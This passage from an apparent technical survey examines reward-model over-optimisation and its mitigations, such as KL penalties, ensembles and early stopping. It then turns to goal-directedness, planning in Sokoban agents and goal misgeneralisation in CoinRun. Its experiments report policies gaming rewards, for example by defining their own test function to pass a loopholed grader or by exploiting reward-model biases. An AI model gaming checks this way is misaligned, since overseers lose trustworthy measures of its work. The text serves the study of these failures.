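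Later papers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or even harmed it, and attributed Qwen's gains to test problems in its training data. In support, Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 could complete only 3.8%. Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score, because the test prompt format reduced the untrained Qwen model's accuracy.

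*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi report that it also found the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model whose prompts contained only random tokens. Adding a mathematics instruction to those prompts changed the outcome sharply, which suggests random updates can strengthen an ability the prompt has already brought out.

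Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. Whatever it is, reward models are hard to judge because a policy's benchmark score can improve even when the reward contains no information about quality.

### What a useful test would measure

A better test would start from the policy and prompts that engineers intend to train on. They would sample the policy's answers and measure how much the reward model's scores vary. Careful graders would then recheck the answers that score above the policy's average, because training will reinforce those. The graders would need to judge how good each answer is, as well as which of two is better, to tell an underrated mediocre answer from an underrated excellent one.

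The test should also look for features that the high-scoring errors share, such as an opening phrase or a citation, and estimate how often the policy produces each feature and how much that feature raises the score. Engineers would have to repeat these measurements during training, because both numbers change with the policy. To validate the test, researchers would use it to predict the true reward after training, across several starting policies and many reward models, with random rewards as a control.

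The number of samples also limits how long a training run such a test can cover. If graders find no overrated answers among 10,000 samples for a prompt, they can be 95% confident that such answers make up less than about 0.03% of the policy's output. In the two-answer example, an overrated answer that starts with a 0.03% share would take over after roughly 1,700 steps of size 1. To rule out a takeover for ten times as many steps, graders would need about ten times as many samples, or a deliberate search for overrated answers.

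## Whether keeping the policy close to its starting point prevents exploitation

Engineers can also keep a flawed reward model and restrict the policy, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The reward model has typically learned from answers similar to the reference policy's, so its scores should be most reliable for such answers. The restriction helps only if it suppresses overrated answers more than good ones.

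### Why staying close should help

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical implementation, which subtracts the KL penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer. The penalty for a token is about β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. An answer that the reference policy would hardly ever produce therefore needs a high score to make up for its penalty.

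Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee for learned rewards that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. Let *r* be that correlation, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward over those outputs. Then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\text{gain in learned reward}}{\sigma_{\text{learned}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

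The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is another measure of distance from the reference policy. It is computed by dividing each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, averaging these ratios over the trained policy's outputs, and subtracting 1. If the bracket is positive, the true reward must have risen. A higher correlation shrinks the square-root term, so the policy can safely move further.

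The table applies the formula to the bread question. The true reward is 1 for the accurate answer B and 0 for both the vague answer A and the fabricated answer C. The correlation is 0.91, and the policies maximise the KL-penalised objective.

| β | Gain in learned reward | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.471 | 0.69 | 3.8 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
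| 0.235 | 1.38 | 48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.217 | 1.46 | 59 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The guarantee works well here, but engineers would have to estimate *r* by carefully grading a sample of the reference policy's answers. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no C. If it contains none, the two rewards agree on every answer in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

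### A KL penalty can act like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had higher learned rewards than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

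The bread example suggests an explanation. At any given KL divergence, the best penalised policy has the highest learned reward of any policy, so it exploits overrated answers most efficiently. Its true reward is at most 0.63 for any β, reached at 0.78 nats. The unpenalised gradient path reaches a true reward of 0.87 after seven steps, at 0.73 nats, because C is still too rare to have gained much probability. Stopping there gives a higher true reward than any penalty setting, assuming penalised training runs to its optimum. If C's score of 2 were accurate, the penalised policy would do better.

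A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. An exploit is sure to stay rare only if it is rare under the reference policy and the permitted divergence is small. If the reference policy produces an exploit 1% of the time, a limit of 0.1 nats allows that rate to rise to about 8%, and 0.5 nats allows 22%. At 4.6 nats, the policy can produce the exploit every time.

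Actual runs often move the policy much further from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues measured policies at distances of 50 to 200 nats. At 50 nats, a policy could always give an answer that the reference policy gives once in 5 × 10²¹ tries, so the divergence alone doesn't show that the reward model is scoring answers like those it was trained on. A tight limit on divergence doesn't steer the policy towards real quality either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, policies with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

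### When a tiny divergence is enough

If a reward model sometimes makes enormous errors, a policy can exploit them while staying close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

A sketch with two outputs shows how it works. Suppose the policy can give an ordinary answer that scores 0 or an exploit that scores *s*, and both have a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives the exploit with probability *q*, and the trained policy gives it with probability α. The average learned reward is then α*s*. If α is small but much larger than *q*, the divergence is approximately

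$$\text{KL}\approx\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

To get an average learned reward of 10, the trained policy needs to give the exploit with probability 10/*s*. The table compares the KL divergence for two ways *q* might fall as *s* grows.

| Exploit's score, *s* | How often the trained policy gives it | KL if *q* = 1/*s*³ (heavy tail) | KL if *q* = e⁻ˢ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
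| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With a heavy tail, a more extreme exploit requires less KL divergence to reach the same average learned reward. If the exploit's score *s* is a hundred times higher, the policy has to produce it only a hundredth as often, while the logarithm in the formula grows slowly. If the policy instead produces the exploit with probability 1/√*s*, the average learned reward is √*s*. As *s* increases, this average grows without limit and the KL divergence shrinks to zero, while the true reward stays at 0. With a light tail, an average learned reward of 10 requires about 10 nats however extreme the exploit is.

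Kwa and colleagues also proved a result that favours the penalty. Suppose each learned score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both have light tails. The best penalised policy multiplies each output's probability by

$$e^{(\text{true}+\text{error})/\beta}=e^{\text{true}/\beta}\times e^{\text{error}/\beta}$$

Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards. At any β, the average true reward rises as much as it would without errors. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if the true rewards and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average true reward rises by 1/β at a divergence of 1/β² nats, half of which comes from selecting for higher errors.

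Independence is a strong condition, and errors that average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre outputs have errors. Nearly all outputs with extreme scores are then mediocre ones with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in true reward. They suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains the over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

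Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was a very inefficient exploit, since giving it 1% of the time would have added about 0.02 to the average reward at a divergence of 13 nats. However, they searched only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

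The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, but training may never find them. Capping the reward model's scores would prevent such policies from earning unlimited reward. However, a cap can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as they do in stock trading.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which appears in their theorem. The new penalty is much heavier on outputs that were rare under the starting policy. When the bread policy raises C from 1% to 70%, C contributes about 3 to the KL divergence and 49 to the chi-squared divergence.

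They measure divergence over the situations the agent visits as well as its actions. In their diabetes simulation, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can stay close to the reference policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on divergence in visited situations increases with that drift. They estimate this penalty by training a second network to tell the trained policy's situations from the reference policy's.

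The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
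| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in all five tasks, which supports some form of restraint. The chi-squared penalty on situations did best in the tomato task, where its median result was higher than that of training on the true reward. It recovered 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward in the diabetes task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. For a chat assistant that gives one answer, penalising situations is the same as penalising actions, and chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

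These comparisons are optimistic for every method, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight. They also report that the chi-squared and situation-based penalties performed well over a wider range of weights. This wider range matters more in practice, because engineers without access to the true reward will often choose a poor weight.

### Reward models that disagree

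An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately, and differences between their scores can show which scores are unreliable. If four models score C at 0 and one scores it at 2, taking the minimum removes the error. The policy can still move far from its starting point where the models agree, so this method restricts it more selectively than a KL penalty does.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models in a gold-model simulation with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO against either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Without a KL penalty, both methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. With either method, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation with no notable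 loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which made the final gold score much worse.

All five models started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared such ensembles with more varied ones, whose members were also pretrained separately. They used human preference data. Comparisons leave each model's scores with an arbitrary zero point, so they had to correct for this before taking a minimum or median across models. The more varied ensembles generally gave a better balance of reward and KL divergence.

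Even so, the policies exploited errors that all the members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models had learned similar associations and extended them in the same way to unfamiliar answers, so their agreement wrongly suggested that their scores were reliable.

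The amount of reward hacking measured also depended on the evaluator. It was higher with a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data than with an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble. The simulation by Coste and colleagues may therefore overstate the benefits of ensembles, because its labels came from a gold model and contained no human biases that every ensemble member could learn.

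Ensembles need extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model, but that model can still be wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Stopping early needs no change to the training objective, but it needs some measure of quality other than the learned reward. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, stopping the run that had no penalties at its best checkpoint would have avoided the later drop in its benchmark score. After that checkpoint, the score for communication problems typical of AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52 by the end of training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A stopping rule based on clinical accuracy alone could have missed most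 of the damage.

Even perfectly timed stopping can only yield a policy that the run passes through. The run with Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties reached a higher peak, so correcting the reward during training produced a better policy than perfect stopping could have.

A growing gradient may warn of exploitation when no trusted benchmark exists. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. The gradient grew sharply when the policy began to exploit the judge and the true reward collapsed. In the bread example, too, the gradient is nearly zero while B dominates and grows as C takes over.

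Instead of stopping the run, Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient. This favours flat regions, where small changes in the policy barely affect the learned reward. They report better results than with a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with language-model judges. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. A policy that always gives C also has a zero gradient, so the penalty can help only by keeping the policy from reaching that point.

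### Restraining the policy under a different prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tried a penalty that constrains the policy less on the task it is learning. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose coded grader had one deliberate loophole. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error. The experiment involved no learned reward model.

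Every training problem came with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, that described the model as an expert Python programmer. The ordinary KL penalty measured divergence from the initial model under this prompt. The alternative, *persona-preserving regularisation*, measured it without a system prompt, when the model shows its default character. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05. The results below are averages of three runs, tested with the training prompt.

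| Training method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Reward hacking here means using the loophole while giving a wrong solution. Without a penalty, the policy used the loophole in about nine out of ten cases where its solution was wrong. It still hacked in 53.6% of answers when the prompt explicitly told it not to. The ordinary penalty prevented hacking but kept only 2.7 points of the 7.4-point gain in accuracy, while the alternative kept 6.2.

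Zhao and colleagues suggest that preserving the default behaviour also discourages hacking under other prompts, so the policy has fewer chances to discover the exploit and be reinforced for it. The hacking result is clear, since rates stayed at or below 0.7% under the four main test prompts even with a penalty weight of 0.01. The accuracy result is weaker, because individual runs varied by several points and the main comparison used only one weight for the ordinary penalty, when a smaller one might have prevented hacking while allowing more improvement.

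A penalty works best against exploits like this one, which the initial model never used in the tests. But learned reward models often overrate things that the initial model already does, such as writing long answers or flattering the user. Keeping the policy close to the initial model would preserve those habits.

### What restraint gives up

Without any restraint, a run can improve at first and still end up worse than it started. A strong penalty prevents this but also limits improvement. At β = 1, the best penalised bread policy gives the fabricated answer only 5% of the time, but it still gives the vague answer 45% of the time. The penalty would restrict C just as much if C were excellent. A light penalty allows more improvement but relies more on the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control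 a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without repairing the reward.

Some recent training runs leave out the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but warn that leaving it out risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge.

Early stopping is the right baseline for judging any of these methods, because an ordinary KL penalty may work no better than early stopping. Researchers would train a policy without a penalty, record its true reward at every checkpoint, and compare that curve with runs at several strengths of each penalty. They would need to train the penalised runs to convergence, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, because stopping them sooner can make a method look worse than it is. Each method should also get the same amount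 of computing time.

A method offers a better trade-off if it reaches a higher true reward than the best unpenalised checkpoint and keeps that reward as training continues. Researchers should choose how strongly to apply it without using the true reward, and score the results with an evaluator that shares no training data with the reward model. The tests should include both errors the reference policy often makes and exploits it almost never uses, because staying close to that policy does little to prevent the errors it already makes.

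## How reward-based updates could make an agent pursue a goal

In situations unlike those it trained on, a policy that consists of habits may fail, while one that pursues a goal can keep pursuing it, even if the goal isn't the one its designers intended. To find out whether training has produced habits or the pursuit of a goal, researchers need a way to measure goal-directedness.

### Scoring behaviour by how well a goal predicts it

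*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. To compute MEG, researchers choose an outcome the agent might care about and a utility function *U* that assigns a value to each version of that outcome. They then measure how much better they can predict the agent's actions by assuming that it pursues *U* than by guessing at random.

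Because an agent can pursue a goal clumsily, MEG uses a whole family of model policies, Π_U. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, the family contains the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, such a policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(*kU*), where *k* = 0 means acting at random and a larger *k* means pursuing *U* more consistently. The score comes from the member that best predicts the actual policy π:

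$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\Big)\right]$$

where *n* is the number of actions available at each step. Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always turns left scores zero, because wanting cheese predicts its turns no better than chance.

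The same calculation can distinguish a habit from reward-seeking. Suppose half of a chat assistant's graders check citations. Those who check approve only honest answers, and the others approve only answers with a fabricated study. An assistant that always adds the study scores zero for pursuing approval, while one that adds it only for graders who don't check scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a gridworld where the agent must reach a corner without stepping onto a cliff. They scored policies that make a fixed share of their moves at random and otherwise choose the best move, measuring each one against the environment's reward. They also searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy, using a neural network to represent the candidate functions.

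| Share of random moves | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as behaviour becomes more random. A second experiment used only optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. The score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for the best utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. A policy can therefore be optimal for a reward that isn't the best description of what it pursues.

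A score also depends on which situations the researchers include. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse that always turns left scores the full 0.69 for pursuing cheese. A low score may just mean that nobody tested the right outcome. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which takes a lot of computation for large tasks.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

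$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}$$

With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are about a million deterministic policies. If optimising random rewards produces a particular policy once in 10,000 tries, its ratio is about 100, because picking policies uniformly at random would produce it about once in a million tries. A stricter version of this measure samples only sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations and so favour policies that look far ahead.

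Nobody can count policies this way for a large network, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which process produced a policy. If it sees equal numbers of both kinds and gives a 90% chance that a policy came from optimisation, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In small random environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy chose to stay where it was, which optimised policies did less. Unlike MEG, the ratio doesn't require anyone to name a candidate outcome, but it also doesn't reveal what the policy pursues. The classifier may also pick up clues that stop working outside the environments it learned from. (Xu and Rivera also tried classifiers on fine-tuned language models, though these distinguished two kinds of training loss and not two kinds of goal.)

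### The argument from credit for outcomes

One view is that reward-based updates tend to produce goal-directed policies because they credit whole trajectories for their outcomes. For example, an agent might be trained to reach a target in thousands of different mazes. A sequence of moves that succeeds in one maze fails in most others, so no fixed sequence gets consistent credit. An internal process that works out which moves lead to the target would help in every maze, so updates from every maze would reinforce it.

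A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are *N* mazes and the agent makes one choice in each, between moving towards the target and moving away. Its logit for the right move in maze *i* is *mᵢ* + *w*, where *mᵢ* is a memorised preference for that maze alone and *w* is a general tendency to move towards the target. All of these start at zero, and the right move earns a reward of 1. The gradients of the expected reward are

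$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_i}=\frac1N\,\sigma'(m_i+w),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma'(m_j+w)$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The mazes are symmetric, so *w* grows *N* times as fast as any single *mᵢ*. With one maze, memory and the general tendency contribute equally. With 1,000 mazes, the general tendency supplies 99.9% of the logit, and it also works in mazes the agent has never seen.

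Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more circumstances. Memorisation also becomes impractical as tasks grow, since an agent can't store a separate answer for every possible puzzle.

The model assumes that the network can already identify which move leads towards the target. In a real maze, this may require searching through many possible paths, and training has to build that ability before it can reinforce it. Training on varied mazes also favours any other strategy that works in most of them. A rule such as "follow the left-hand wall" might be reinforced as much as a search for the target, even though it doesn't represent the target. The argument is therefore stronger against memorised actions than against general rules of thumb.

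### The argument that reward is not what the agent wants

A second view is that training can produce goals, but reward will usually not be one of them. Alex Turner argues for this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner thinks reward is better understood as a signal that changes the network, though textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as if it produced reward optimisers.

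Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update to the robot's network. While the robot is tidying, its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would try to press the button itself, since its training has never reinforced decisions aimed at the button. He adds that a robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to press it, because that could replace its goal with a desire for button presses.

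Turner thinks that selecting for policies that get high reward is not enough to show that training will eventually produce one that pursues reward. The same reasoning would imply that people care most about spreading their genes, because evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people care more about food, friends and children. Training also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes into a red bin, training selects just as strongly for putting rubbish in the bin as a goal, or for approaching red things, as for pursuing reward.

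Turner also rejects the argument from convergence theorems, which guarantee the reward-maximising policy only if the agent explores enough. An agent that never tries the button gets no update from pressing it. Still, he expects capable agents to value reward to some extent, though not as their main motive, and an agent that already acts to get reward would have that motive reinforced. He says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.

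Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same argument by comparing reinforcement learning to dog breeding. People often compare it to giving a dog a biscuit whenever it sits, so that it learns to sit for biscuits. In Ringer's version, someone asks 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. After many generations the dogs sit on command, although none has ever had a biscuit. Similarly, the training code uses the reward to change the policy's parameters, but the policy never receives the reward as an input.

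This is accurate for a plain policy gradient, but the separation is less clear in the many systems where the policy shares layers with a critic, which learns to predict returns. Training on rewards then shapes the features that the policy uses, although this still doesn't make reward the policy's goal.

The gradient depends on which changes would make the rewarded move more likely, not on what caused that move. Both essays are sometimes summarised as saying that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, but this isn't true in general. Turner's original version said something similar, and he corrected it in November 2022 for that reason. In the maze model, *w* starts at zero, so the tendency to move towards the target has no influence on the agent's first move, yet *w* gets the largest update of any parameter. Training could therefore strengthen a feature that tracks reward before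 that feature has influenced any decision. This weakens Turner's argument that reward-directed decisions have to come first, but not his point that many other features would get the same update.

The two views are more compatible than they first appear. Ringer accepts that training favours a policy that optimises some internal goal if that goal correlates closely with the reward. As *two notions of a goal* points out, learning from feedback and acting on what was learned are separate processes once an agent's training has ended, but they happen together in an agent that keeps learning. An update can therefore select parameters for the outcomes they produce without giving the policy a desire for reward. The remaining dispute is over how often training produces goals instead of rules of thumb, and which of the outcomes that accompany reward the policy ends up pursuing.

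### How a model-free method can produce a planner

A model-free method can produce an agent that plans, because "model-free" describes only the training algorithm. The policy's network can still learn to predict the effects of its actions if that leads to better ones.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They trained their networks with a policy gradient and a critic. The programmed reward was 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target. The main network had a memory arranged like the grid and ran through its layers three times before each move, but had no built-in search procedure.

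After a billion steps, this network solved 99% of unseen levels. Three networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. The extra computation improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, as one would expect if the agents were using it to plan. It did not improve the performance of a simpler recurrent network.

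These results favour the first view, since the levels varied too much for the agent to succeed by memorising them. They also show that varied rewards aren't enough by themselves. Guez and colleagues trained a large and a small version of the network with the same reward on the same 10,000 levels. The large one did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the small one 33.5 points worse, so the difference came from the networks.

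Better performance with more thinking time is only indirect evidence of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same type, using *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never".

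The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the raw board description that the agent receives as input, so the network had computed information about its own future moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the agent stood still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with further computation.

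A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans directly. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

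| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The agent therefore used these internal plans to choose its moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a separately trained network of the same type, in which individual memory channels represented the directions in which the agent or a box was likely to move.

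### When planning appears during training

Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. They measured how well probes could read each copy's plans and how many more levels it solved when given five extra steps to think. The two measures rose together, and the network benefited reliably from extra time only once its plans were well formed. This fits the idea that the plans produced the benefit, but many abilities improve during training, and the interventions used only the finished agent.

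*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) tracked the benefit of thinking time over a longer period of training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels while shrinking on medium ones. The agent had probably become good enough to solve many medium levels without the extra time. A small benefit late in training therefore doesn't show that an agent has stopped planning.

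Neither study tracked a general goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues applied their score to policies they had constructed, and Xu and Rivera used random or already optimised policies in small environments. The evidence from Sokoban shows a component of goal-directed behaviour emerging during training, but only in one kind of task with a programmed reward. It also doesn't identify the goal precisely, because putting boxes on targets and earning reward always happen together.

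### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents after separating outcomes that had always occurred together in training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

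"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong target. The paper reports this in several games, all with agents trained using PPO.

| Game | During training | During the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere | Ran to the far right |
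| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reward for reaching the line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem, 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

Counting coins alone would have hidden some of this, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for the baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

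Even "the end of the level" was too simple a description of the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, away from those positions. The policy and the critic had learned to favour different things, although they had trained on the same rewards.

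This result fits both views. The agent coped with varied obstacles, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves, and it pursued something that had accompanied reward rather than the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues inferred the target from the behaviour of fully trained agents, so they can't tell whether an agent pursued the coin early in training and stopped later. "Move right" may also be closer to a rule of thumb than to a goal. They did define goal-directedness formally, by whether a model of an agent with a goal explains the behaviour better than a model without one, but they could compute this only in a small gridworld.

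More varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue it anywhere in the level. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large region.

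### Why a higher learned reward does not identify the goal

Suppose engineers train the CoinRun agent twice with the same random numbers, first with a reward for touching the coin and then with a reward for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, each trajectory earns the same reward in both runs. Every update is then identical, so the network ends up with the same final parameters whichever reward the engineers used.

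The goal an agent learns depends on which features its network learns most easily. Suppose an agent chooses between moving left and right using one feature that indicates the coin's direction and another, twice as strong, that always indicates right. During training the coin is always on the right, so the two features agree. The weight on the stronger feature grows twice as fast, and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so that feature contributes four times as much to the logit. If the contributions are 4 and 1, the agent moves towards the coin 99% of the time in training. When the coin is on the left, the features conflict and the agent moves towards it only 5% of the time.

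Improving the reward model wouldn't prevent the goal misgeneralisation seen in CoinRun, because the reward there was already correct. Unlike reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation leads to a low score once the coin moves. Engineers who saw only the training scores wouldn't notice either problem. A chat assistant's learned reward could rise whether its policy aims to inform users, aims to please graders, or has picked up phrases that happen to score well.

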